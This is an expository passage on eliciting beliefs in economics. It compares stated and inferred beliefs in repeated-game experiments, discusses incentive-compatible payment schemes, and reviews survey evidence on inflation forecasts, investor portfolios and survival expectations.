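Possajennikov's players would have earned more by forecasting from a simple count of past moves than they did from their own forecasts, but the count may be a worse guide to what the forecaster will do next. When two people play a game many times, a researcher can ask them every round what they expect, or can calculate what they ought to expect from the moves they have seen. Two experiments compared these approaches and reached opposite conclusions.

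### Sixty rounds against the same opponent

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had 28 students at New York University play the game below 60 times, always with the same partner. Each point was worth 5 cents. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

If the row player believes her opponent will choose Green with probability *g*, she expects 3 + 3*g* points from Green and 5 − 2*g* from Red, so she should choose Green when *g* is above 40%. The column player should do the reverse. Before each choice, players wrote down how likely their opponent was to choose each colour, and they earned up to 10 cents a round for these predictions under the quadratic scoring rule.

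Researchers usually infer beliefs in a repeated game by counting the opponent's past moves. Fictitious play counts every past round equally, and the Cournot model counts only the last one. Weighted-history beliefs lie between the two. The researcher multiplies a round's weight by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each round that has passed since. Suppose the opponent has played Green, Red and Red, in that order. The inferred chance of Green in the next round is 33% under fictitious play and zero under the Cournot model. With weighted history and a γ of 0.9, the three rounds have weights of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the chance of Green is 0.81/2.71, or about 30%.

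Players chose the best response to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, compared with about 55% for beliefs inferred from fictitious play or the Cournot model. Random choice would give 50%, so 75% is halfway between chance and perfect consistency, which is close to the figure for several of the one-shot games described earlier. In Nyarko and Schotter's data, stated beliefs and fictitious play predicted different colours for 739 of the 1,680 choices, and players followed their stated belief in 540 of those, or 73%.

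Stated beliefs still predicted play better than inferred beliefs when players met a new, randomly chosen opponent each round. Players' choices matched their stated beliefs 79% of the time and the predictions of fictitious play 67% of the time.

Nyarko and Schotter also measured the size of each error. They used each kind of belief to predict the probability that a player would choose Red, then averaged the squared difference between that probability and the actual choice. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Stated beliefs scored 0.126, fictitious play 0.228, and weighted-history beliefs with a separate γ for each player 0.206. A reinforcement model, in which people repeat whatever has paid well and need no beliefs, scored 0.247. In a follow-up, *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, they found that stated beliefs were also much better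 than reinforcement at predicting when players would change their behaviour between rounds.

Individual players differed widely around these averages. One player's stated beliefs predicted every choice that player made, while those of at least three others predicted choices barely better than a coin toss.

### Good predictions of oneself, weak predictions of the opponent

Players earned an average of $4.26 for their stated beliefs over the 60 rounds. They would have earned $4.43 by reporting fictitious-play beliefs and, under the payment formula, $4.50 by writing 50% every time. But the formula was quadratic, which penalises forecasts that swing widely, as these did. Under a linear rule, the same statements would have earned $3.27, compared with $3.08 for fictitious play and $3.00 for always writing 50%. In the game itself, best responses to the stated beliefs would also have earned slightly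 more than best responses to fictitious-play beliefs (4.19 points a round against 4.15). So the stated beliefs contained a little information about the opponent.

The stated beliefs moved by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next, while the fictitious-play beliefs, which are historical averages, soon settled down. Much of the movement in the stated beliefs must have been related to the choices, because the stated beliefs predicted choices better than the historical averages did. If the movement had come only from careless reporting, it would have weakened the link between statements and choices.

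It is harder to tell whether the belief or the choice came first. Players stated a belief before each choice, but someone who had already decided on Red could have stated a belief that made Red look sensible. Nyarko and Schotter found evidence against one version of this, in which players secretly follow fictitious play (responding to the historical average of their opponent's choices) and then justify the result, because too many choices fitted the stated belief but not the historical average. But a player who picked a colour on a hunch and then stated a belief to justify it would produce the same data as one who acted on her belief.

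Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang later showed the first ten rounds of some of these games to observers, who predicted the last five of those ten rounds without playing. According to Schotter and Trevino, observers paid under a proper scoring rule forecast more accurately than the players had. Having to choose may have influenced the players' stated beliefs, or playing may have left them less attention for forecasting.

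The experiment also shows how an inferred belief can mislead. When Nyarko and Schotter chose the γ that brought weighted-history beliefs closest to each player's statements, the values clustered around 1, so old rounds counted about as much as recent ones. When they estimated γ from the choices instead, the average was close to zero, as if people remembered only the last round. If the statements were right, a researcher who had only the choices would have drawn the wrong conclusion about memory. But even the best γ matched the statements poorly, because the statements jumped from round to round while the weighted-history beliefs mostly followed a smooth path through the middle of them.

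### Adding a prior to the history

Rutström and Wilcox used a game with a much larger temptation. The row player chooses Up or Down, and the column player chooses Left or Right. Up and Left gives the row player $3.80 and the column player nothing. Down and Right gives the row player 20 cents, and the other two combinations give the column player 20 cents. Students at the University of South Carolina played 36 rounds with the same partner.

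The experimenters did not ask 40 of the pairs about their beliefs. In another 46 pairs, each player named the action she expected from her partner and earned nothing for being right. In the remaining 46, players chose a probability in steps of ten percentage points and could earn up to 10 cents a round under the quadratic rule.

A simple count of past moves gives no belief for round 1, because there is nothing to count. Rutström and Wilcox therefore added a prior belief *b* that the partner will play Left, and a strength *s*, the number of rounds of experience that the prior is worth. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be 1 for each round in which the partner played Left and 0 otherwise. After three rounds, the belief in Left is

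(γ³*sb* + γ²*x*₁ + γ*x*₂ + *x*₃) / (γ³*s* + γ² + γ + 1).

The numerator is a discounted count of the times Left was played, including the imaginary rounds behind the prior, and the denominator is a discounted count of all rounds. Rutström and Wilcox then looked for the values that best explained the row players' choices.

| Group | Estimated prior for Left | Strength, in rounds | Partners who played Left in round 1 |
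|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 89% | 0.3 | 40% |
| Unpaid guess | 62% | 1.2 | 22% |
| Paid probability | 45% | 5.4 | 35% |

To see what strength does, take a partner who plays Left, then Right, then Right, and set γ at 0.9 for both players.

| Row player | Before round 1 | After Left | After Right | After Right again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 89%, strength 0.33 | 89% | 97% | 53% | 35% |
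| Prior of 45%, strength 5.4 | 45% | 54% | 46% | 39% |

The player with the weak prior starts out far too hopeful but abandons her belief almost at once, while the other player starts closer to the truth and changes her mind slowly. After three rounds, they are four points apart.

The estimates of the priors are rough, with a standard error of 29 points on the 89% and almost 4 on the strength of 5.4. The row players' actual beliefs may also have been far from 89%. A player drawn to Up by the $3.80 will choose it more often than she would from her belief alone, and in a model that explains choices by expected payoffs, that attraction may appear as a belief in Left. The same difficulty arose in the trust game, where people handed over money at odds they would have refused in a draw from an urn.

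### When the calculated beliefs did slightly better

Rutström and Wilcox compared the two approaches using the players who were paid for their stated probabilities. They also tried an extended formula in which a player keeps a separate count of what her partner did after each of the four possible outcomes. She might notice, for example, that her partner usually switches to Right after she has won the $3.80. When the formula was fitted, these separate counts had a weight of about 30%, and the overall history had the rest.

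The table gives the average log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the action a player took. The last column converts it back into a probability, where a coin toss would give 50%. The models also differ in other ways between the two experiments, so the useful comparisons are within each experiment.

| Experiment | Beliefs used to predict choices | Log likelihood per choice | Typical probability of the actual choice |
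|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | Stated | −0.615 | 54.0% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | Fictitious play | −0.684 | 50.5% |
| Rutström and Wilcox | Stated | −0.581 | 55.9% |
| Rutström and Wilcox | Weighted history | −0.577 | 56.2% |
| Rutström and Wilcox | Extended weighted history | −0.570 | 56.6% |

Inferred beliefs predicted play only slightly better than stated beliefs. Statistical tests found no clear difference in fit between the ordinary weighted history and stated beliefs. For the extended version, one of three tests found a clear difference, another found a borderline one, and the third found none. Stated beliefs were somewhat better than the ordinary weighted history at predicting changes in a player's choices, but that difference was also uncertain.

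The calculated beliefs also had an advantage, because Rutström and Wilcox chose the prior, its strength and the weight on the separate counts to fit the same choices the beliefs were meant to predict, while the stated beliefs came straight from the players. But three useless extra parameters would typically add only a point or two to the total log likelihood, and the extended formula leads by about 18 points across all 46 row players, so it probably captured something that the stated beliefs missed.

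### Why the two experiments disagree

The payoffs are one likely reason. In the Green and Red game, a player should switch colours when her belief crosses 40%, so a jump from 30% to 60% changes her better choice. In the other game, the row player earns more from Up in a single round whenever the chance of Left is above 5%. Players could state beliefs only in multiples of 10%, so every answer except zero favoured Up. A researcher could therefore use changes in the stated belief to judge how attractive Up was, but hardly ever to judge which action was better.

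Rutström and Wilcox checked whether the coarse scale mattered by rounding the beliefs from the Green and Red experiment to the nearest ten points, and the fit did not get worse. This suggests that rounding matters little in a game with its threshold at 40%, but it could matter more when the threshold is 5%.

The column players' results also suggest that the payoffs matter. These players had only 20 cents at stake whichever action they chose, and Rutström and Wilcox report that all the column players' results closely resembled those from the Green and Red game. In an experiment by David Danz, Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler using games with three actions, stated beliefs again predicted choices better than beliefs inferred from past moves. The evidence that inferred beliefs predict better therefore comes mainly from one player role in one game with very lopsided payoffs.

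Repeated play also gives people a reason to act against their beliefs. A row player who chooses Up every time teaches her partner to play Right, so she may sometimes choose Down although Up would pay more in that round. The estimates suggest that players took account of this. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment in which pairs played games with three actions for 20 rounds. Every pair that settled on the equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching alone, included a "teacher" who kept choosing the equilibrium action before it was the best response to his own stated belief. A researcher who counted only best responses would have called the teacher inconsistent, though his stated belief may have been accurate.

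### Is a stated belief just another estimate?

Rutström and Wilcox argue that a paid statement of belief, like a calculated belief, is only an estimate of a latent belief. A player may work out what to do largely without being aware of it and notice only an inclination to choose Up. If an experimenter then asks how likely her opponent is to choose Left, she has to infer a belief that could have caused that inclination. She has only partial information about her own thinking and may be mistaken about how it works.

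Wolff and Bauer (2018) reach a similar conclusion because, in their model, people draw from a range of possible beliefs but cannot observe that range directly.

On this view, whether stated or inferred beliefs are the better estimate depends on the kind of error each contains. Suppose a player's latent belief in Left is steady at 40%, but her reports miss it by 20 points in either direction, while a formula always infers 30%. The formula's average squared error is 100, compared with 400 for the reports. If her latent belief instead swings between 20% and 60% and she reports each swing correctly, the reports have no error and the formula misses by 10 or 30 points. A long series of choices can help tell these cases apart, because swings in the reports will predict changes in behaviour only if they reflect something that also affects the choices.

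A player's statement can be useful even if it predicts her choices less well than a formula does. Manski argued for asking people about their beliefs because choices alone cannot separate beliefs from preferences, as the 89% prior illustrates. But asking has to measure the belief without changing the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

### Asking can change the opening rounds

Rutström and Wilcox designed their experiment mainly to test whether asking players for their beliefs changes how they play. They used simulations to choose a game and a number of pairs likely to reveal an effect. Over the first twelve rounds, row players who stated probabilities and were paid for accuracy chose Up at a different rate from those who were asked nothing, although the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.04 in one version of the test and 0.055 in another). There was no clear difference in the last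 twelve rounds. Asking players to name the action they expected, without paying them for accuracy, made no detectable difference at any stage, and neither kind of question affected the column players.

Inferred beliefs also explained the paid group's choices better. These row players responded more strongly to expected payoffs, and their estimated priors were closer to what their partners did. In the group that wasn't asked, inferred beliefs took about twenty rounds to become as accurate as the paid group's were at the start. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the question made row players consider why a partner would ever choose Left, which made them focus less on the $3.80 prize. The column players had no such prize to distract them, so thinking harder changed little.

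Schotter and Trevino are not very concerned about this effect, since asking may even save the experimenter time if it only helps people reach the same behaviour sooner. That may be true for studies of how people play once their behaviour has settled. But a prior belief has most of its influence in the opening rounds, before experience replaces it, so a method that alters those rounds is a problem for studies of what people believed when they arrived.

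They also object that the result depends on one elaborate learning model. The estimated priors do depend on it, but the difference in the first twelve rounds comes from comparing how often people chose Up. Rutström and Wilcox report that other versions of the model gave the same significant differences.

The experiment does not show that payment caused the change. The paid players chose a probability from a table with eleven rows of possible earnings, while the unpaid players just named an action, so the questions also differed in precision and in how long they took to answer. An unpaid question about probabilities might have made people think just as hard.

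Asking players for their beliefs may have changed how they played the Green and Red game, though any effect was small. Nyarko and Schotter ran a version without belief questions and concluded that behaviour was essentially the same. Choices matched fictitious play 59% of the time without the questions and 55% with them. The difference in play narrowly missed significance at the 5% level in one overall test (*p* = 0.063) but was significant in another, which allowed older rounds to count less (*p* = 0.0145). Studies of one-shot games have mostly found no effect of asking.

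### Contributions to a common pot

The evidence from public goods games is more confusing. Suppose four people each have $10 and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter adds 60% to the pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar returns 40 cents to the person who gave it, so a purely selfish player does best by keeping everything, whatever she expects the others to give. The group earns most if everyone gives everything.

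In a 2000 paper, Rachel Croson compared groups that played such a game with and without belief questions. She paid for accurate beliefs using a linear rule. People gave less when she asked what they expected from others, but the difference disappeared by the end of the game. This fits the idea that asking speeds up learning, since contributions in these games usually fall as people gain experience. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, ran a similar experiment and did not find the effect. They point to small differences between the experiments but say none fully explains the conflicting results.

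Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found the opposite of Croson's effect. They compared groups given no belief question, an unpaid question or a paid one. Payment made beliefs more accurate and tended to raise contributions above those in the other two conditions. Schotter and Trevino report that this increase grew over the ten rounds.

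Faster learning cannot easily explain this, because contributions moved away from the selfish choice and the gap widened with experience. Many people give more when they expect others to give, and Gächter and Renner found that contributions rose slightly more steeply with beliefs when people were paid for accurate beliefs. Perhaps paying people to think about what others will give makes them more inclined to match it. In Croson's experiment, the same kind of question may have drawn people's attention to how much they could gain by keeping their money. It is hard to tell in advance which reaction a given question will produce.

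Gächter and Renner's design is more informative about payment than the experiment with the $3.80 prize, because it includes a group that received no reward for stating beliefs about contributions. This group's contributions did not rise as the paid group's did, so the reward seems to have mattered, not just the question. But Rutström and Wilcox note that Croson found effects on play even when she asked people, without any reward, to name the action they expected in simple two-action games, including a prisoner's dilemma.

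### When does a paid question leave the choice alone?

Paying for accurate answers can change behaviour by making another action more profitable. Pęski and Stewart work out when a researcher can avoid this. Their theory covers questions whose answer depends on what the person chose, such as how likely she is to have answered correctly. They call such a question incentivizable if, under some payment scheme, only a truthful answer earns the most on average and the actions that were best without the question are still best with it, whatever the person believes.

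One question that always works is how much the person expects to earn from her choice. Take a row player in the Green and Red game who thinks the colours are equally likely. She expects 4.5 points from Green and 4 from Red. If the researcher divides points by six, these become 0.75 and 0.67. The researcher then uses a version of the matching-probability method. A computer draws a chance between 0 and 1. If the draw is above her report, she wins a prize with that chance. Otherwise, her chance of the prize is her actual payoff divided by six. A truthful player with a scaled expectation of *m* wins with an overall chance of

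(1 + *m*²)/2.

That is 78% if she chose Green and 72% if she chose Red. The question gives her another reason to choose the action she already preferred.

More generally, the method works when the quantity in the question equals the participant's payoff plus something she can't affect. A researcher can therefore ask what the participant would pay to replace her choice with the one that turns out to be best. If a multiple-choice question pays only for a correct answer, the researcher can also ask for her chance of being right, because that is her expected payoff on a different scale.

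Paying a student for her estimate of her chance of a high test score can change how she answers the test. Suppose two true-or-false questions depend on the same fact, which she has forgotten. If she answers them consistently, she gets both right or both wrong, and if she answers inconsistently, she gets exactly one right. Her expected score is one either way, so a test that pays for each correct answer gives her no reason to prefer either plan. But her chance of a perfect score is 50% if she answers consistently and zero if she doesn't. If a researcher pays for her estimate of that chance with the quadratic rule, she can answer inconsistently, report 0% and collect the full payment. The matching-probability method would instead give her a reason to answer consistently.

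Pęski and Stewart find the same kind of problem in Niederle and Vesterlund's competition experiment, described earlier, where participants earned a bonus for guessing their rank correctly. Someone with little hope of winning the tournament could earn the bonus by doing badly on purpose and guessing that she came last.

Asking what an opponent will do in the current round is simpler, because players choose at the same time and neither can affect the other's choice. The researcher can use a standard payment rule, with the precaution against hedging described earlier. Over many rounds, though, players can make each other more predictable. In the Green and Red game, the two payoffs always add up to eight points, so a pair could agree on a fixed pattern without lowering their combined payoff, and each player could earn the full 10 cents for every forecast. Nyarko and Schotter worried about this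 and kept the forecast payments small. They found no sign that anyone had tried it.

A payment scheme can meet both conditions and still change what people do, because the theory covers only the financial incentives. Pęski and Stewart suggest that the effect Rutström and Wilcox found may have more to do with how people think than with the money. This is plausible because the forecast could earn at most 10 cents, compared with $3.80 for the game. Researchers could avoid mentioning the question until after the choice, but in a repeated game that works only once. Rutström and Wilcox propose a detailed scale of verbal answers, which might reveal something about beliefs while interrupting the game less than a table of payments does.

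## Do unpaid survey expectations predict decisions outside the laboratory?

Survey researchers relied on verbal scales for decades before they asked for numbers. The General Social Survey asks American workers whether they are very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their jobs within a year. The answers are hard to compare because one worker may call a 10% chance "fairly likely" while another reserves the phrase for a 40% chance. Manski argues that surveys should ask for a percentage instead.

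### How surveys ask

The simplest numerical format is the percent-chance question. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, which Manski designed with Jeff Dominitz, interviewers first explained the scale from 0 to 100 and let people practise on the chance of rain tomorrow. They then asked workers how likely they were to lose their jobs in the next 12 months and, if they did, how likely they were to find another at least as good. Among 3,561 workers interviewed between 1994 and early 1998, the average answer for job loss was 15% and the median was 5%. Unlike answers such as "fairly likely", percentages can be used to calculate other probabilities. If a worker gives a 20% chance of losing her job and a 60% chance of then finding one at least as good, her answers imply an 8% chance of ending up worse off (0.2 × 0.4).

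A survey can ask people to forecast a quantity such as inflation with a single number, called a point forecast. This is quick, but it doesn't show how uncertain they are, and the number may be the mean, median or mode of their beliefs. For a density forecast, respondents divide 100% among a set of ranges, or bins, and researchers fit a smooth curve to the answers. The two formats usually agree fairly well. When Armantier and colleagues used both to ask about inflation, more than 80% of the point forecasts were compatible with the average implied by the same person's percentages.

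Fewer people answer when the questions are harder. According to Manski, 95% or more usually answer a percent-chance question about a single event. About 80% complete a series of questions about the range of their future income, and 65% completed a similar series about their future public pension.

Survey respondents use the whole scale from 0 to 100, although sceptics warned Manski in the early 1990s that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100. Respondents round to the nearest 5%, except near the ends, where they give answers such as 1% or 98%. They choose 50% more often than 45% or 55%, though Manski does not consider the excess large. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves an answer by at most 2.5 percentage points, which hardly matters when people differ by 20 points or more. It matters more for rare events, because rounding 3% up to 5% raises the stated risk by two thirds.

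An answer of 50% is harder to interpret, for the reasons the laboratory experiments showed. Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities. Someone who thinks the odds are even could then answer 50%, and someone with little idea of the odds could answer 20% to 80%.

### The case for asking

Juster's questions about cars and appliances show why a percentage can predict behaviour better than a yes or no. He supposed that people say they intend to buy only if they think the chance that they will is above some threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a hundred households that each have a 30% chance of buying a car will all say no, even though about 30 of them will buy one.

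Manski also argues against assuming what people expect, as economists do when they lack such data. Some studies of college enrolment assumed that young people know how earnings vary with ability. Another assumed that students expect to earn the average income of earlier graduates, whatever their own ability. Manski showed that if students ignore ability when forming expectations, an economist who assumes otherwise may wrongly conclude that students do not care what a degree will earn them. He also thinks it implausible that students know the returns to college, since labour economists with large data sets still disagree about them.

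Asking improves on assuming only if the answers have something to do with the beliefs that guide decisions.

### Inflation forecasts and ten paid choices

Armantier and colleagues tested this with members of an American internet panel, who received $20 for each of two surveys, the first in the summer of 2010 and the second about five months later. Respondents forecast inflation over the next 12 months and earned nothing for accuracy. The researchers had a reason not to pay for accuracy, since people's wealth depends on inflation and they could have used a paid forecast to hedge. An investment task followed more than 30 questions after the forecast, and respondents had not been told about it before their first forecast.

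The task had ten questions, each offering a choice between two investments. Investment A paid $550 if inflation over the next year was zero and $50 less for each percentage point of inflation, down to a minimum of $50. It paid $600 if prices fell by 1% or more. Investment B paid a fixed sum, which rose in steps of $50 from $100 in the first question to $550 in the tenth. Half the respondents saw the questions in the reverse order.

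Someone who expects 4% inflation expects A to pay $350. If she is risk neutral, she should choose A while B pays $300 or less, be indifferent when B pays $350, and choose B once it pays more. If she expects 7% inflation, she expects A to pay only $200 and should switch three questions sooner. A cautious person should switch earlier than a risk-neutral one, because B is safe.

After each survey, the researchers drew two participants and one of the ten questions, and a year later they paid those two people what their choices on that question had earned. Nearly 700 people completed the task each time, so the average person stood to gain only about a dollar, although respondents did not know the odds.

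About nine in ten respondents made choices consistent with some belief about inflation, switching from A to B no more than once. Among them, people who forecast higher inflation chose A less often. Those who never chose A had forecast inflation of 9.3% on average in the first survey and 10.2% in the second, and the average forecast generally fell as the number of A choices rose. On average, respondents' choices were close to those that risk-neutral investors with the same forecasts would make. People who described themselves as willing to take financial risks also stayed with A for longer, as theory predicts.

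Individuals' choices matched their forecasts less closely. In theory, a risk-neutral person whose forecast is one point higher should choose A one time fewer. Instead, one extra point was associated with only 0.18 fewer choices of A in the first survey and 0.21 fewer in the second. Forecasts, risk tolerance and the other measured characteristics together explained 22% to 29% of the variation in choices. The averages match more closely because averaging the forecasts of everyone who made the same choices cancels much of the error in individual forecasts.

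Only 32% of respondents in the first survey and 41% in the second switched where a risk-neutral person with their forecast would have. Most respondents were therefore not simply finding their own forecast in the payment table and switching there to look consistent.

### Changes within the same person

Comparing different people cannot rule out that some lasting trait, such as gloominess, might affect both forecasts and choices. Armantier and colleagues therefore also compared each person's answers across two surveys, using the 502 people who made usable choices in both. Three quarters of them had changed their forecasts by at least half a point. People who raised their forecasts tended to choose A less often than before, and the correlation between the two changes was −0.49. About 20% moved in a direction that theory could not easily explain, even allowing for small changes.

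The researchers also tested the size of the changes. They used each person's first set of answers to estimate how much she disliked risk, then used that estimate and her new forecast to predict her second set of choices. The prediction was exactly right for 41% of people and within one question for 64%. If people had chosen at random, it would have been exactly right for 16%.

These forecasts predicted choices even though they were inaccurate. The average inflation forecast rose from 4.1% to 4.8% between the surveys, but inflation over the following year was 3.8% after the first and 2.9% after the second. People still shifted their money towards the fixed payment, which was consistent with expecting higher inflation.

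The match was weaker among people with less education or less skill with numbers. A person who got three of six questions on numeracy and financial knowledge right was 16 percentage points more likely to change her choices in the wrong direction than someone who got all six right. People who had not gone to college were 15 points more likely to do so than those with some college or a bachelor's degree. These respondents may have made careless forecasts, but the investment task also required some arithmetic, so they may instead have forecast sincerely and then chosen badly.

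Armantier and colleagues call their study a first step, since it shows that people can use their inflation forecasts when a task prompts them to. But a household deciding whether to replace its car may not think about inflation at all.

### How random error hides a link

Part of the gap between 0.2 and 1 could come from noise in the forecasts. Suppose a person's choice depends on her latent belief *b* with a slope of β, but she reports *r* = *b* + *e*, where *e* is random error unrelated to her belief or to anything else that affects her choice. A researcher who relates choices to reports will find, on average, a slope of

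β × Var(*b*) / [Var(*b*) + Var(*e*)].

If belief and error have the same variance, the estimated slope is half of β. For example, people whose forecasts are six points above average have true beliefs only three points above average, because the other three points are error. Their choices respond to the three points of belief, but the researcher divides the response by six. The correlation shrinks less, to 71% of its true value, because it is multiplied by the square root of one half rather than by one half.

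Noise alone could reduce a slope of 1 to 0.2 only if its variance were four times that of the beliefs, which seems too much for the inflation survey. People's point forecasts and the averages implied by their percentages correlated at about 0.77, so errors specific to one format can account for only about a quarter of the variation. Some of the remaining gap comes from the task, since a person who expects 15% inflation cannot choose A any less often than one who expects 10%. Errors that affected both formats, or mistakes in the choices, could explain more of the gap.

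Noise is a bigger problem when a researcher studies changes in belief, because each change contains the errors from two reports. If people's beliefs barely move between interviews, most of the reported change may be error. The correlation of −0.49 is therefore more impressive than it looks. Even if choices had followed beliefs perfectly, at least 24% of the variation in reported changes (0.49 squared) would have to reflect real changes in belief, and more if the choices were noisy too.

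Asking again repairs some of this. The average of *n* reports with independent errors has an error variance of only Var(*e*)/*n*, so when belief and noise have equal variance, two reports recover two thirds of the true slope and four reports recover four fifths. A researcher with two reports can do better still by calculating

Cov(choice, *r*₂) / Cov(*r*₁, *r*₂).

The errors in the two reports are unrelated, so the denominator is the variance of the belief, and the whole expression equals β in a large sample.

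The correction is incomplete if the errors in the two answers are related. Someone who misunderstands what inflation means will probably misunderstand it in both questions, and someone who answers 50% to avoid thinking may do so twice. Asking twice also doesn't remove consistent distortions, which can make a link look stronger than it is. If everyone reports a chance halfway between their belief and 50%, a ten-point difference in reports reflects a twenty-point difference in beliefs, so the measured slope is twice the true one.

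### Investors' forecasts and their portfolios

The best evidence on real decisions comes from clients of the asset manager Vanguard. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) matched clients' unpaid survey answers to their accounts. The 2020 revision covers 46,419 responses from February 2017 to June 2020. The average respondent was 60 years old, had $520,000 at Vanguard, kept 67.5% of it in stocks and expected the American stock market to return 4.6% over the next year.

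Investors who expected higher stock returns held slightly more of their portfolios in stocks. Each extra percentage point of expected return was associated with an extra 0.69 percentage points of the portfolio in stocks, so an investor who expected a 10% return held about 3.5 percentage points more in stocks than one who expected 5%.

To judge whether that is small, Giglio and colleagues compared it with a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, in which the best share to hold in stocks is

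(expected return − safe return) / (γ × variance of returns),

where γ measures risk aversion. With a γ of 4 and returns that vary by about 20 percentage points a year (a variance of 0.04), each extra point of expected return should add 6.25 points to the share in stocks, about nine times what the investors did. Extreme caution cannot explain the difference. A γ of 36 would produce the right slope, but if people expected stocks to beat safe assets by six points, it would also have them keep only about 4% of their money in stocks.

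Noise in the survey answers explains some of the low slope. The survey asked for next year's return both as a point forecast and as the percentage chance of each of five ranges, and the two answers correlated at only 0.49. When Giglio and colleagues used both answers in a version of the correction described above, the slope rose to 1.18. The table compares this slope with the corrected slopes for different kinds of investor.

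| Investors | Extra share in stocks per point of expected return |
|---|---|
| All, before correcting for noise | 0.69 points |
| All, corrected | 1.18 points |
| Traded under 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.74 points |
| Traded over 4% a month | 1.76 points |
| Little or no confidence in their forecast | 0.81 points |
| Extremely confident | 1.45 points |
| Active, attentive and confident, in accounts free of capital gains tax | 3.55 points |
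| Merton's model, with γ = 4 | 6.25 points |

Among people who trade often, watch their accounts and trust their own forecasts, the link between belief and action is much closer to what the theory predicts, although the estimate of 3.55 is imprecise (standard error 1.33). Giglio and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from obstacles to acting on beliefs, such as inattention and taxes, and not from bad measurement. In support of this, the link was no stronger among people who took longer over the survey than among those who hurried.

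 The confidence result is less clear, because people who are unsure of a forecast may also report it less consistently.

The timing of trades fits this account. Investors whose expectations changed between two surveys were not noticeably more likely to trade. But among investors who did trade, each extra percentage point of expected return at the start of the period made buying stocks 1.5 percentage points more likely, and each percentage point by which that expectation rose during the period added about 1 more. An unpaid forecast therefore helped predict whether a person who traded would buy or sell, but barely helped predict when she would trade. After the stock market crash of March 2020, the average expected return fell by more than four percentage points, but investors changed their portfolios only slightly.

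Only 2.5% to 4% of clients answered the first time Vanguard contacted them. Those who took part were about twice as rich as those who did not and logged in to their accounts twice as often. If attentive people act more on their beliefs, the link between stated expectations and decisions is probably weaker among investors as a whole.

### Survival, retirement and spending

People's expectations about their own lives also help predict what happens to them. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks respondents to estimate their chance of living to 75 or 85. Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry reported in 2002 that respondents who survived to a later interview had originally given themselves chances about 50% higher than those who had died.

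An American who delays claiming her public pension gets a larger monthly payment, which is worth more the longer she lives. In 2004, Hurd and two colleagues found that people who gave themselves a very low chance of survival retired and claimed earlier than others, but the differences were not large. Most people claimed as soon as they could, whatever they expected. As with the investors, this common habit limited how much beliefs could affect behaviour. Poor health may explain part of the difference, since it can both lower a person's expectation of survival and force her to stop working.

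A 2009 study by Atsushi Inoue, Lutz Kilian and Fatma Burcu Kiraz, however, found that households' consumption decisions predicted inflation better than their stated expectations did, according to *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024). The exception was highly educated households, which fits the pattern in the investment experiment. Perhaps other households know more about prices than they can express as a number.

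However, this comparison tests accuracy, not whether households act on their forecasts. Inferring expectations from spending also required an assumption about how households choose between spending now and saving for later. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred expectations may help predict inflation even if no household held them.

### Does the belief cause the decision?

An investor may buy stocks because she is optimistic, or persuade herself to be optimistic because she already owns them. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict her portfolio, but it matters to a central bank that wants to influence spending by changing what people expect.

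Researchers can estimate how beliefs affect decisions by changing beliefs at random. They ask everyone for a prior belief, give a randomly chosen group some information, such as an official inflation forecast, and ask again. Later they compare what the two groups do. Suppose the information lowers expected inflation by two points on average, and the informed group goes on to spend 6% more on cars and appliances. The estimated effect is then 3% more spending for each point that expected inflation falls. Random errors in unpaid answers mostly cancel out in the group averages, so they make this estimate less precise but do not shrink it, as they would shrink the slope in an ordinary regression of spending on stated beliefs.

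Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, in *How Does Consumption Respond to News About Inflation?*, did this with Dutch households and tracked their monthly spending. Households that came to expect higher inflation sharply cut their spending on durable goods. The estimates for everyday goods were too imprecise to show an effect either way. The unpaid answers therefore captured a change in belief that later affected large purchases.

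The direction of the effect is surprising, because someone who expects prices to rise has a reason to buy a washing machine now. Coibion and colleagues suggest that the households also became more pessimistic about their real incomes. If so, the experiment shows that the information changed spending, but the change was not due to expected inflation alone. This is a general weakness of the method, since news about one thing usually changes what people think about others.

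The calculation also depends on measuring the change in belief correctly. A respondent who has just read an official forecast may repeat it to be agreeable. Her belief then seems to move further than it did, and the effect of each point looks too small. If inattentive respondents give answers that understate how much they learned, the effect looks too large. Payment may change these measurements, since Drobot and colleagues found that it roughly tripled the measured response to such information.

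## Do paid beliefs predict choices better than unpaid ones?

Most experiments that compare paid and unpaid beliefs test only their accuracy. Very few check both kinds against what the same people choose. Gächter and Renner's public goods experiment does, but paying for accuracy also changed how much people contributed. The slightly steeper link between paid beliefs and contributions may therefore reflect different behaviour rather than better measurement. The other comparisons come from a two-player game and surveys of American households and Dutch investors.

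### Equally accurate, but better at predicting choices

Trautmann and van de Kuilen found in *Belief elicitation* that paid beliefs predicted participants' own behaviour better than unpaid ones, although the two were equally accurate and coherent. The five payment methods they tested make different allowances for risk aversion and similar complications, but *Belief elicitation* reports no differences among their results. Paying at all therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of payment method.

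Two sets of answers can be equally accurate even when only one predicts behaviour well. Suppose 60% of opponents cooperate, half the participants believe the figure is 80%, and the other half believe it is 40%. If everyone reports honestly, every answer is 20 points off, but a researcher can tell the optimists from the pessimists. If people instead answer so carelessly that optimists and pessimists are both as likely to say 40% as 80%, every answer is still 20 points off, but the answers no longer help predict what anyone will do.

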